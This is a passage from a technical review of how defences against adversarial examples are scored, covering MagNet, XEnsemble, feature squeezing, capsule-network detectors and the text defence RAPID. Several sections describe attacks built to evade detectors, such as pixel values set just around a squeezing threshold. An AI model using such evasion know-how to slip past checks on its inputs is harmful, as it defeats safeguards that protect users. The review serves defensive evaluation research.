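The false-positive rates of zero don't show how many of the flags were avoidable. The detector with the threshold of 0.5 makes the same three copies as the ensemble, and the ensemble gets the right answer from them for about 72% of attacked images. Since the detector flags 96.6% of attacked images, at least two-thirds of all attacked images must be ones that the detector flags and the ensemble answers correctly. The copies of those images contained enough information for a right answer, but the detector used it only to raise an alarm. None of these images counts as a false positive, because the system's own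 answer would have been wrong without a repair step.

### Credit for attacks that never worked

Like MagNet's score, PSR counts attacks that never fooled the classifier as successes for the defence. On ImageNet this matters most for the iterative attack that aims for the least likely class, where MobileNet gets 21% of the images right with no defence. The three-copy ensemble scores 96% on this attack. Even if its successes include all of that 21%, it handled 75 of the remaining 79 points, or 95%, so the effect on its result is small. The effect can be larger for a weaker defence. Cutting the image down to 16 levels per colour scores 83% on the same attack, but if its successes include the same 21%, it handled only 62 of the 79 points, or 78%.

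With a weaker attack, PSR can look like a success even when the defence has done harm. Chow and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign attack fooled their undefended MNIST classifier only 46% of the time, so the classifier was still right 54% of the time. With both autoencoders in place, PSR was 40%, so the defended system gave fewer right answers under attack than the undefended classifier. Its DSR was still 83%, because TSR added 43%, but for 28% of the attacked images the system withheld an answer that would have been right. A "no defence" column beside PSR would have made the loss obvious.

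### Only the sum for the full system

Wei and colleagues split the ImageNet results into PSR and TSR only for the first layer. For the team of models and the cross-layer system in the paper's title, they report a single figure for each attack. The averages in the text are 95.1% for the best team alone and 94.1% for the same team after a 6-degree rotation of the input. They label the scores behind these averages "prediction accuracy" in one table and "defence success rate" in another, but both labels can be correct only if the system never flagged an input.

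The first layer's scores also appear under the heading "defence accuracy", but the split shows that about 11 points of the average are flags rather than right answers. Meng and Chen made the same mistake with MagNet, though here the paper reports a PSR that makes it visible. The other layer's 95.1% may consist almost entirely of right answers, since several of the individual models classify more than 80% of the attacked images correctly, but nobody can confirm this without a PSR for that layer.

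The two averages also show that adding a layer doesn't always help. Rotating the image first made the team slightly worse, and Liu and colleagues think this is probably because errors from the rotation carry over into the vote. They got 97% when only MobileNet received the rotated copy and the other models received the original.

All of these results come from fixed attacks on MobileNet alone. Liu and colleagues concede that existing attacks would still work on a fixed team as a whole, so they propose drawing a team at random from a pool. For ImageNet, though, the pool contains only three teams, all of which include MobileNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The largest team has five members, so under a simple majority vote, an attacker who made those three networks agree on a wrong class would succeed whichever team the system drew. The system would then return the wrong answer without flagging the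 input, and both PSR and TSR would fall.

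## XEnsemble: the sum on benign data and in averages

In 2020, Wei and Liu applied the same metrics to a larger system called XEnsemble. They also began using the sum of repaired and flagged inputs in the score on benign images and in an average that mixes attacks with a different kind of input.

That other kind is the out-of-distribution input, which belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for a picture of a cell phone or an apple, but it still assigns one of its ten. The classifier in Wei and Liu's tests labelled them "airplane" and "bird".

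Like the 2019 system, XEnsemble runs cleaned copies of an image through a team of models and flags the image when the models' class probabilities differ too much. In one illustration, a team classifies a photograph of a horse correctly under six of seven attacks and flags it under the other. It also flags all four out-of-distribution pictures. A second team, chosen at random, labels one of those pictures, a cell phone, as a dog because two of its models happen to give that label.

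### Refusals entered as benign accuracy

Wei and Liu tested three ways of choosing the team: at random, at random from a list of teams whose members tend to disagree, and a fixed choice that they call the best. They ran each team with and without the cleaned copies. These are the ImageNet results when nobody attacks:

| System | Right answers | Flagged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, undefended | 69.5% | 0% | 69.5% |
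| Random team | 67% | 10% | 77% |
| Random team from the list | 69% | 6.5% | 75.5% |
| Best team | 67% | 13.5% | 80.5% |
| Random team, cleaned copies | 68% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| Random team from the list, cleaned copies | 67.5% | 7% | 74.5% |
| Best team, cleaned copies | 71.5% | 17.5% | 90% |

Wei and Liu read the last column as accuracy. They write that the benign accuracy of all three ensembles is higher than MobileNet's, and credit "the power of ensemble learning". In the column of right answers, all three teams without cleaned copies do worse than MobileNet alone, and so do two of the three with them. Only the last row has a real gain. It is two points, and that version refuses more than one benign image in six. (Its parts add up to 89%, so one of its three figures must be slightly off.)

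MagNet's scoring rule gave credit for flagging an attack but treated a flag on a benign image as an error. With the sum, a flag on a benign image counts as much as a right answer. The score is 1 − B4/B, where B is the number of benign images, so flagging can never lower it. Suppose MobileNet refused a random 13.5% of images. It would still answer 69.5% of the rest correctly, which is 60.1% of the total, and adding the refusals would bring its "accuracy" to 73.6%. Random refusals alone would therefore gain about four of the best team's eleven extra points.

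The sum may even have influenced which team Wei and Liu called the best. They say they chose it for the disagreement among its members, but by their own measure several other teams on their ImageNet list disagree more. The chosen team has the highest "benign ensemble accuracy" on that list, at 80.5%, and their choice for CIFAR-10 also has the highest on its list.

A reasonable reply on XEnsemble's behalf is that some of the flagged images would have been misclassified, and withholding a wrong answer is useful. If the benign test again used 200 images, MobileNet gets 139 right and 61 wrong, while the best team without cleaned copies gets 134 right and 39 wrong, and flags 27. The team gives five fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones than MobileNet, and many operators would accept that trade.

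How good the flags are depends on how the 27 split between B2, where the ensemble's own answer would have been right, and B3, where it would have been wrong. Wei and Liu don't report the split. The two extremes are far apart:

| | All 27 in B3 | All 27 in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's accuracy with flagging switched off | 67% | 80.5% |
| Benign false-positive rate | 0% | 16.8% |
| Share of the ensemble's errors that it flags | 41% | 0% |

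So 80.5% could be the ensemble's true accuracy with flagging switched off, but only if it would have classified all 27 flagged images correctly. If it would have misclassified them all, the ensemble is a slightly worse classifier than MobileNet that usefully flags some of its own errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that anyone whose defence can refuse inputs should report how this affects accuracy on clean data, and suggests plotting a curve over the possible thresholds. The sum can't show this effect, because it never falls when the system refuses an image.

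The CIFAR-10 results rest on 10,000 benign images, so chance matters less. The undefended classifier, a network called DenseNet, gets 94.84% right. The best team without cleaned copies gets 94.12% right, or 72 fewer images, although its sum is higher than DenseNet's, at 96.04%. With cleaned copies, the share of right answers falls to 88.84%, which is six points, or 600 images, below DenseNet, but the sum is 94.46%, only 0.4 of a point below. Wei and Liu misprint the share of flags in that row, but subtraction gives 5.62%.

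The sum also leaves out information needed to decide whether to add cleaned copies. Averaged over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, adding them raises the best team's DSR from 87.1% to 97.1%. Of those ten points, 5.6 are extra right answers and 4.4 are extra flags. On benign images, adding the copies loses 5.3 points of right answers. An operator therefore gains about as many right answers per hundred attacks as it loses per hundred benign images, and most operators see far more benign images. Against one C&W attack, adding the copies leaves DSR at 97% but lowers PSR from 96% to 88%.

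Wei and Liu then use 94.46% as XEnsemble's benign score when they compare it with nine other defences. Five of these never flag anything, so their benign scores count only right answers. Among these five, defensive distillation, which trains a classifier on softened probabilities, scores 91.2%, and a form of adversarial training that uses attacks on several models scores 89.9%. Both give a higher share of right answers than XEnsemble, whose 94.46% includes only 88.84% right answers.

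The benign scores of the pure detectors can't be sums either. A detector with no repair step withholds some of DenseNet's answers but changes none, so its sum could not fall below DenseNet's 94.84%. The detectors NIC and LID score 91.2% and 94.4%, so Wei and Liu must have used a stricter rule for them than for XEnsemble.

The out-of-distribution results also leave out ordinary images that XEnsemble flags. Wei and Liu report a "detection error", which is the mean of the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the system misses and the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. When they show the CIFAR-10 system pictures from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, XEnsemble misses 0.2% and has a detection error of 0.001. This error is exactly half of 0.2%, so it includes no ordinary images flagged by mistake. XEnsemble's other detection errors follow the same pattern.

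The rivals' error scores in that comparison do count benign images wrongly flagged. Wei and Liu set each rival's threshold so that it accepts 95% of benign images. One detector catches 95% of the TinyImageNet pictures and has a detection error of 0.05, the mean of 5% missed and 5% wrongly flagged. If XEnsemble's score included the 5.62% of benign images it flags, its error would be about 0.029. That would still be the lowest, but its lead over the nearest rival, at 0.038, would be much smaller than in the printed figures.

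### Eleven attacks and two sets of other pictures

Wei and Liu's comparison of XEnsemble with nine other defences ends with an average DSR over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 images and two sets of 10,000 out-of-distribution pictures each, one from TinyImageNet and one of scenes from LSUN. Out-of-distribution pictures have no correct class, so Wei and Liu set their PSR to zero, which makes their DSR equal to their TSR.

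A defence that only repairs has no way to flag an input, so it scores zero on both sets whatever it does. PGD adversarial training is the clearest case. It trains the classifier on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong iterative attack. Its scores on the eleven attacks add up to 7.93, which gives

$$\frac{7.93}{11} = 72.1\% \quad \text{on the attacks}, \qquad \frac{7.93 + 0 + 0}{13} = 61.0\% \quad \text{overall}.$$

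A repair-only defence that returned the right answer for every attacked image would average 11/13, or 84.6%. It would score lower than NIC, which detects inputs that break the usual patterns inside the network but doesn't repair them.

Wei and Liu print only the overall averages. All the averages in the next table were calculated for this report from their scores for each attack, and the overall ones differ slightly from the printed values for NIC (96.9%) and LID (73.3%). Feature squeezing is a detector that compares the model's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it.

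| Defence | Entered as | DSR, 11 attacks | DSR, attacks and other pictures | PSR, 11 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Detection only | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| XEnsemble, best team with cleaned copies | Both | 97.1% | 97.5% | 87.4% |
| MagNet | Detection only | 94.0% | 94.1% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | Repair only | 72.1% | 61.0% | 72.1% |
| LID | Detection only | 70.8% | 74.0% | 0% |
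| Defensive distillation | Repair only | 70.7% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Feature squeezing | Detection only | 62.6% | 65.1% | 0% |

NIC beats XEnsemble on the attacks by an average of 0.9 of a percentage point, with eleven scores that add up to 10.78, against 10.68 for XEnsemble. The two other sets add 0.905 and 0.921 for NIC, and 0.998 and 0.996 for XEnsemble. This puts XEnsemble first, with a total of 12.674 against 12.606 for NIC. Including these sets also moves PGD adversarial training from ahead of LID and feature squeezing to behind both.

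XEnsemble's first place depends on how much the out-of-distribution pictures count. It overtakes NIC once they make up about 10% of the average, and here they make up two of the thirteen columns, or 15%. If Wei and Liu had used only one of the two sets, NIC would have stayed narrowly ahead with either one. The right weight is not obvious. Every column counts the same, although each attack has 100 images and each of the other sets has 10,000.

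Wei and Liu justify putting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs in one table by treating them as a single problem, since both deceive the model. They want one defence that handles both. A classifier that calls an apple a bird has failed, so a zero isn't unfair to it. But the *XEnsemble project* page describes two tasks, correcting adversarial examples and identifying out-of-distribution inputs, and the average mostly reflects the fact that some defences never attempted the second.

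Out-of-distribution detection is also easy to add to the PGD-trained classifier. The simplest detector in Wei and Liu's out-of-distribution comparison catches 82% of the TinyImageNet images and 85.4% of the LSUN images. If it did as well on this classifier without changing the attack scores, the defence's average would rise from 61.0% to 73.9%. In practice, it would also flag some attacked images, including some that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

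Ranking by PSR gives a different order from either average. XEnsemble leads by 15 points, followed by PGD adversarial training and defensive distillation, and the detectors all score zero. XEnsemble's best result is how often it answers correctly under attack, but this barely shows in an average that puts it half a point ahead of NIC.

MagNet's PSR of zero is doubtful. Wei and Liu correctly list MagNet among defences that cannot give a flagged input a repaired label, but it does repair inputs that it doesn't flag. Unless they ran only the detectors, which are half of MagNet, some of its 94.0% consists of right answers and its PSR is above zero.

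### Averages and the worst case

Carlini (2019) had earlier objected to similar averages in DEEPSEC, a platform that ran many published attacks and defences in one framework and ranked them by their averages. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, an unfinished draft, argues that an average over different threat models (different assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do) has no meaning, and compares it to forgetting the units in a calculation. Wei and Liu's average combines even less similar things, since two of its columns involve no alteration by an attacker.

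Carlini also criticised DEEPSEC's average detection rates because its detectors had false-positive rates between 1.5% and 9.0%, and a detector that flags more benign inputs should catch more attacks. The same problem probably affects the comparison with XEnsemble. On benign data, LID scores 0.4 points below the undefended classifier, NIC 3.6 points below and MagNet 7.5. LID might catch many more attacks if it were set to refuse as many benign images as MagNet does. Results in papers that propose attacks are also hard to compare. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), some report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit on the change to the input, and others report the median size of the change.

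A further objection is that attackers don't pick attacks at random. They can try several and keep whichever works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends scoring each image by its worst result and only then averaging over images:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x} \; \min_{a} f(a(x)),$$

where $a(x)$ is image $x$ after attack $a$, and $f$ can be read as 1 if the defence copes and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the lowest score in a table of attacks is not enough. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which introduced a tool for combining attacks, gives an extreme example. Suppose there are $n$ attacks and $n$ images, and each attack fools the model on a different image. Every attack has an error rate of $1/n$, so the worst of them looks harmless, but an attacker who chooses the right attack for each image succeeds every time.

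Wei and Liu used the same 100 images for every attack, so their table puts limits on the worst case. XEnsemble's failures on the eleven attacks add up to 32. If they all fell on different images, 32 of the 100 images would be vulnerable to at least one attack. If they overlapped as much as possible, the number would be seven, its count for the fast gradient sign attack. Its worst-case DSR is therefore between 68% and 93%. NIC's failures add up to 22, with at most ten on one attack, so its range would be 78% to 90% if it faced the same images. The published scores don't show which defence would do better against an attacker who can choose among the attacks, and a one-point gap would be small for 100 images anyway.

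All of these scores are for an attacker who knows the target classifier but not the defence. Wei and Liu also tested attackers who know more, using six versions of C&W on CIFAR-10. For this test they left out the cleaned copies and gave the system five supporting models to draw on. When the attacker knew only the target, DSR averaged 96.2%. When the attacker also knew two of the supporting models, it fell to 60.5% for a fixed team and to 84.2% if the system drew a new team for every image. Wei and Liu give only the sum here, so it isn't clear how much of the 84.2% comes from right answers. When the attacker knew all five, DSR was 0% with either kind of team, so every attacked image got a wrong answer and no flag.

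## Feature squeezing and the undetected rate: which attacks should count

MagNet's score and PSR both count attacked images that never fooled the classifier. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) counts those images separately. Wei and colleagues later ran its detector at several thresholds, and Wei and Liu included it in their comparison with XEnsemble.

### How feature squeezing works

A digital image holds more detail than a person needs to recognise it, and Xu and colleagues argue that this spare detail gives an attacker more opportunities to alter the image. Squeezing removes some of it through fewer colour levels, median filters and patch averaging, the same kinds of cleaning that Wei and colleagues later used. On MNIST, turning every pixel pure black or white often works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that shifts each pixel by up to 0.3 can't push one that began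 below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the midpoint.

The classifier then processes the original and each squeezed copy. If $g(x)$ is its list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $q_i(x)$ is the $i$-th copy, the suspicion score is

$$s(x) = \max_i \lVert g(x) - g(q_i(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

If the system doesn't flag the image, it returns the classifier's label for the original. The system needs several squeezers because each suits different attacks. For example, reducing colour levels does little against an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, but a median filter removes most of those pixels. The drawback of taking the largest difference is that, for a benign image, it picks the copy that squeezing damaged most.

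The results depend heavily on how the threshold is chosen. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a shorter paper by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), uses the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on an even mix of attacked and benign images. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy was 87.5%, but the detector flagged 20.3% of benign images, a result they blame on a weak classifier. In the main paper, they reject this method because most inputs in service are benign. They instead set the threshold without any attacked images, so that at most 5% of the benign images in a training half exceed it, and test on the other half.

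### Successful and failed attacks

For each attack, Xu and colleagues altered 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Not every attempt worked. The fast gradient sign attack fooled the MNIST classifier on only 46 of the 100. They therefore give one detection rate for successful attacks and another for failed ones:

| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Benign images flagged |
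|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The ImageNet detector flags 8.3% of benign images, well over the intended 5%, although Xu and colleagues describe all three rates as near 5%. These rates may not be BFPs in the strict sense, because the benign images seem to include some that the classifier gets wrong. MobileNet mislabels about 30% of ImageNet photographs, and its probabilities for those are likely to be less stable under squeezing, so the ImageNet BFP could be lower.

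About 14% of the MNIST attacks failed, so pooling the first two columns to cover all attacked images would lower the detection rate from 98% to about 87%. The extra misses would all be images that the classifier still labels correctly.

It is less clear what the system should do with a failed attack, so Xu and colleagues leave failed attacks out of their ROC calculation. They still regard flagging one as useful, because someone probing an online classifier may fail many times before succeeding, and an operator who notices the failures can block the attacker early. Wei and colleagues count such a flag as a false positive. As with other flags, which view is better depends on whether anyone other than the attacker is waiting for the answer.

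On CIFAR-10, the detector is also weaker against two attacks than the averages suggest. It catches 21% of successful fast gradient sign attacks and 55% of successful attacks using the iterative version, against at least 77% for each of the other nine attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two older attacks make changes too large for the squeezers to remove.

A comparison with MagNet's detectors, without its reformer, shows how much detection depends on the threshold. To match MagNet's false-positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, Xu and colleagues had to raise their threshold, and detection of successful attacks fell from 98.2% to 78.8%. MagNet's detectors caught 95.6%. On CIFAR-10, at a matched false-positive rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing detected 61.9% and MagNet 50.5%. Wei and Liu later reported an average of 62.6% for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, far below the 84.5% in the table,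 possibly in part because of a strict threshold.

### The same filter as repair and as detector

Xu and colleagues also tested having the classifier label only the squeezed copy of each image. Nothing is flagged in this setup, so squeezing acts only as repair. For CIFAR-10, the table compares these results with the detection rate of the same filter used alone as a detector, with the threshold again meant to flag 5% of benign images.

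| Filter | Right answers under attack | Right answers on benign images | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27% | 94.84% | – |
| 5 bits per colour | 20.55% | 94.55% | 30.9% |
| 4 bits per colour | 44.82% | 93.11% | 44.6% |
| Patch averaging | 53.00% | 91.18% | 55.1% |
| 2-by-2 median | 77.27% | 89.29% | 83.6% |

In the last row, repair lowers accuracy on benign images by 5.55 points through wrong labels, and the detector rejects a similar share, about 5%. Under attack, repair gives the right label for 77% of images, while the detector flags most of them.

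Detection can succeed where repair fails, because an attacked image is flagged if squeezing makes the model's output very different, even if the new output is still the wrong class. Against one C&W attack aimed at the least likely class, the median filter restores 83% of the labels but detects every successful attack in the detection test.

On these numbers, repair looks like the better use of the median filter, but Xu and colleagues advise against using a squeezer alone because an attacker could exploit the squeezing. Suppose the system turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. An attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the squeezed copy can be any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. The detector would easily flag this image, because the classifier's outputs for the grey original and the squeezed picture are so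 different.

An attacker who knows about the detector must make the classifier give a wrong answer while keeping the score below the threshold. Xu and colleagues tested such an attack on MNIST and counted it as successful only when it did both. With no limit on the changes, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, but many of the resulting images were unrecognisable. With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate was 1%. They didn't run this attack on the colour datasets.

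### The undetected rate

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, turned the two conditions into a general measure they call the joint success rate. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, it gives a system credit for attacks that its classifier resists.

Their choice of threshold makes the results hard to use. They report the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of benign inputs refused. Their best system has a peak rate of 15%, so at that threshold it would also refuse 15% of benign inputs. The threshold also changes with the attack, but an operator has to set it before knowing which attack will come.

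Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, call essentially the same quantity the undetected rate, but fix the threshold on benign images. For $N$ attacked images $x'_i$ with true labels $y_i$, the rate for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, is

$$R_u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x'_i) \ne y_i \ \text{ and } \ d(x'_i) \le \theta \right],$$

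where $f$ gives the classifier's label, $d$ is the suspicion score, $\theta$ is the threshold, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class $t_i$, and its rate is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x'_i) = t_i \ \text{ and } \ d(x'_i) \le \theta \right].$$

Qin and colleagues argue that the share of attacks detected is not enough to judge a defence, since a detector doesn't need to detect attacks that fail. If an attack fools the classifier on 10 images out of 100 and the detector flags exactly those 10, the detection rate over all 100 is 10%, but the detector has caught every wrong answer.

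The untargeted rate, $R_u$, is A4/A in the worked example. $R_t$ can be smaller than A4/A because it leaves out accepted images with a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. That group can be large. In the shorter paper by Xu and colleagues, one targeted C&W attack on CIFAR-10 produced the attacker's chosen label for 3.3% of images after median filtering, while the classifier labelled 67.2% correctly. The other 29.5% had some other wrong label.

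### A detector that redraws the image

Like MagNet's detector, Qin and colleagues' compares an image with a reconstruction, but the reconstruction depends on the label the classifier assigns. Their classifier is a capsule network, or CapsNet, which has a separate group of outputs for each class. Each group describes how an object of that class would look in the image, such as its slant or thickness. A second network redraws the image from the predicted class's group alone. If an attack causes a 7 to be classified as a 3, the redrawn digit usually matches the image poorly. The system flags an image when its distance from the reconstruction is above the 95th percentile for benign validation images, which sets the false-positive rate at 5%.

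For comparison, they built two ordinary convolutional networks, one that redraws the image from the winning class only and one that redraws it from all classes together. They then designed an attack on the detector that alternates between pushing the image towards the wrong class and making the redrawn image match better. These are the results for targeted attacks, with the success rate before the slash and the undetected rate after it. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

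| Attack | CapsNet | Ordinary, winning class only | Ordinary, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard PGD | 86% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| MNIST, aware of the detector | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| SVHN, standard PGD | 84% / 46% | 99% / 90% | 100% / 86% |
| SVHN, aware of the detector | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

On MNIST, the aware attack fools CapsNet's classifier far less often than standard PGD does, because it must also evade the detector. However, about a third of its images get through, compared with none for standard PGD. On SVHN, the detector misses 97% of the aware attack's images that fool CapsNet, so CapsNet's lead over the other two networks comes almost entirely from its classifier being harder to fool.

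Qin and colleagues also plot the undetected rate against the share of benign images flagged, as the threshold varies. CapsNet has the lowest curve on all the datasets in that comparison. When the detector flags nothing, the undetected rate equals the attack's success rate, whereas an ordinary miss rate would be 100%. For the aware attack on CapsNet with MNIST digits, the curve starts at about 51%. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the rate, which reaches zero when the system rejects every image, including the benign ones.

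Even at a 5% false positive rate, the detector can withhold many more right answers than wrong ones on clean images. CapsNet misclassifies 0.6% of untouched MNIST digits, and 0.2% are both misclassified and unflagged, so the detector stops about 0.4 wrong answers per 100 images. If it flags about 5% of the test images, as intended, it withholds roughly ten right answers for each wrong one it stops. That may be worthwhile under constant attack, but it is a poor trade-off when nobody is attacking.

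### Deflected attacks

All of these rates assume that an altered image keeps its original label. Qin, Frosst and colleagues questioned that assumption a year later in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Their new version of CapsNet constrains the attacker so much that an undetected image often has to resemble the target class. If the attacker wants the classifier to read a 0 as an 8, the image may look like an 8 to people too. They call such an attack "deflected".

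To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label SVHN digits. Five people labelled each image, without being told the purpose. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. For attacks made on a substitute copy of the defended network and then transferred to it, the workers saw the attacker's target class in 69.7% of the images that fooled the network and escaped detection. For similar attacks on an ordinary network, the figure was 14.3%.

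A repair is defined by the original label, which people would no longer give to a deflected image. Suppose that 70 of the 100 inputs in A4 of the worked example were deflected. By the original labels, the undetected rate is 10%. By the labels that people would give, the system answered those 70 correctly, so they belong in A1 and the undetected rate is 3%. PSR can also count an error as a repair, when a defence returns the original label for an image that now looks like something else. An evaluator who wants to claim deflection has to collect new labels for both kinds of image.

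The claim doesn't extend to every dataset. Qin and colleagues concede that attacked CIFAR-10 images don't reliably look like the target class, although they are harder to identify than the originals. On that dataset, they report an undetected rate of 28.9% for their aware attack, at a false-positive rate of 5%, and this can't be discounted as deflection. Two rival detectors did much worse, at 97.8% and 98.4%.

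### Multiplying success by the miss rate

When a paper gives an attack's success rate and a detector's miss rate separately, it is tempting to multiply them. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, print this as a formula:

$$\text{success under detection} = \text{miss rate} \times \text{attack success rate}.$$

The formula is exact if the miss rate is measured only on the same attack's successful images. With any other miss rate, it can be badly wrong.

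In the MNIST test of feature squeezing, the attacks succeed on 85.5% of images and the detector misses 1.85% of the successful ones, so the undetected rate is about 1.6%. The miss rate over all attacked images, including those where the attack failed, is about 13%. Multiplying that by 85.5% gives 11%, which is seven times too high. That calculation would be right only if 85.5% of the missed attacks had succeeded, and most of them failed.

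Mixing two attacks is worse. For CapsNet on MNIST, the detector misses none of the successful standard PGD images and 66% of the successful images from the aware attack. Combining the figures in different ways gives these results:

| Success rate from | Miss rate from | Product | Measured undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 86% | Standard, 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aware, 50.7% | Aware, 66% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
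| Standard, 86% | Aware, 66% | 57% | none, no such attack |
| Aware, 50.7% | Standard, 0% | 0% | none, no such attack |

The third row overstates the danger from either attack. The aware attack gets through a third of the time, although the fourth row suggests complete safety.

The shortcut is harmless when nearly every attack succeeds, because the miss rate and the undetected rate are then almost equal. Qin and colleagues rely on this for the two rival detectors in their 2020 comparison. Their own classifier is harder to fool, so the two rates differ. The defence-aware attack succeeds on 46.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and on 28.9% it also escapes detection. If both figures describe the same attacked images, the detector misses 62% of the successful attacks, and more than half of all attempts fail regardless of detection.

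Even a correctly calculated product can mislead when the attack is weak. Lorenz and colleagues look for traces of an attack in an image's frequency pattern, and test their detector against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the version that uses only the image. They give no false-positive rate, but they give the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. The last column is calculated from that score, assuming the test used equal numbers of attacked and benign images.

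| Largest change per pixel | Attack success | Miss rate | Product | Benign images flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 28% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 41% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% | 41% |

The detector misses nearly half of the attacks in the last row. The product there is almost as low as in the third row only because the attack rarely works. The attacker does best at 1/255, where the change is large enough to fool the classifier fairly often but small enough to escape detection. MagNet had a similar weakness at intermediate attack strengths. If the estimates in the last column are roughly right, the detector also flags a large share of ordinary images in the lower rows, which the product doesn't measure.

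A more compact format puts the false-positive rate in the name of the measure. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) report "SR@5", the share of targeted attacks that reach their target class undetected when the detector's false-positive rate is 5%. This is $R_t$ at a stated threshold. They note that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of images reach the target class and the detector flags none of them, or that all of them do and it flags 6%. An operator would have to fix the classifier in the first case but could also improve the detector in the second, so the success rate before detection is worth reporting too.

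## RAPID and injected attractors: defences that detect first and repair afterwards

The undetected rate measures how many harmful attacks get past a detector, but not what happens to the ones it catches, which some defences then try to repair. Wei and colleagues' 2019 ensemble instead tries to repair inputs first and flags only those it fails to repair. The order affects the calculation, because a detect-first defence often reports its repair rate as a share of the attacks it detected.

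### Two rates that multiply

Suppose 1,000 attacked inputs all fool a classifier. A detector catches 90% of them, and a repair step restores the right answer for 90% of those.

| Outcome | Inputs | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and repaired | 810 | 81% |
| Detected, not repaired | 90 | 9% |
| Missed | 100 | 10% |

The defence repairs 90% of the attacks it detects but only 81% of all attacks, so reporting "90% repaired" overstates its success by nine percentage points. If the detector caught only 30% of attacks, the same repair step would still fix 90% of those detected, but the defence would repair just 27% of all attacks.

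Adding the two rates is worse. Here the sum is 180%, which is clearly impossible, but lower rates can give a believable total. If a detector catches 50% of attacks and the system repairs 40% of those, the sum is 90%, even though the system repairs only 20% of all attacks, flags another 30% without repairing them and misses 50%. The sum counts every repaired input twice, because each one was also detected.

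If $d$ is the detection rate and $r$ the repair rate among detected attacks, the correct figures are

$$\text{PSR} = dr, \qquad \text{TSR} = d(1-r), \qquad \text{DSR} = d.$$

DSR is therefore just the detection rate, and a repair step that never worked would leave it unchanged.

These formulas assume that the system withholds its answer when a repair fails, which requires it to detect the failure. The two defences below don't check whether a repair worked. Their repair steps always return a label, so if the operator uses that label, the 90 failed repairs become wrong answers. PSR is still 81%, but TSR is zero and the other 19% of attacks all cause errors.

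### How RAPID repairs a sentence

*The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2024) describes RAPID (Reactive Perturbation Defocusing), a defence for text classifiers against attacks that replace a few words with similar ones. In the paper's example, a classifier labels "This is the most intriguing exploration of alienation" correctly, but mislabels it when an attacker changes "exploration" to "investigation".

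Yang and Li prepare the defence by attacking the training texts with three programs. PWWS swaps in synonyms, TextFooler replaces the most important words while limiting changes to meaning and fluency, and BAE uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context. They then train one model, based on the language model BERT, both to classify texts and to detect attacked ones.

In use, RAPID works in three steps:

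1. The model predicts a label and decides whether the text is adversarial. If not, the system returns the label.
2. If the text looks adversarial, RAPID runs PWWS on it, looking for further word changes that move the model away from its current label. In the example, changing "intriguing" to "interesting" restores the right answer.
3. RAPID makes three such rewrites, compares the model's internal representations of them, and returns the label of the one most similar to the others.

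The second step relies on the current label being false. Repair is almost automatic on a dataset with two labels, because flipping back a label that an attack has flipped must give the right one. With ten labels, the rewrite has to produce the right label out of the other nine.

### Five accuracies and their denominators

Yang and Li report five accuracies. For the second and fifth, they build the attacked dataset by replacing each test text with its adversarial version if the attack succeeded and keeping the original if it didn't.

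| Name | What counts as correct | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Nature accuracy (NTA) | Right label | All original test texts |
| Attack accuracy (ATA) | Right label, before the defence acts | The attacked dataset |
| Detection accuracy (DTA) | Recognised as adversarial | Successful attacks |
| Defence accuracy (DFA) | Right label after repair | Successful attacks, by the formula; detected attacks, by the text |
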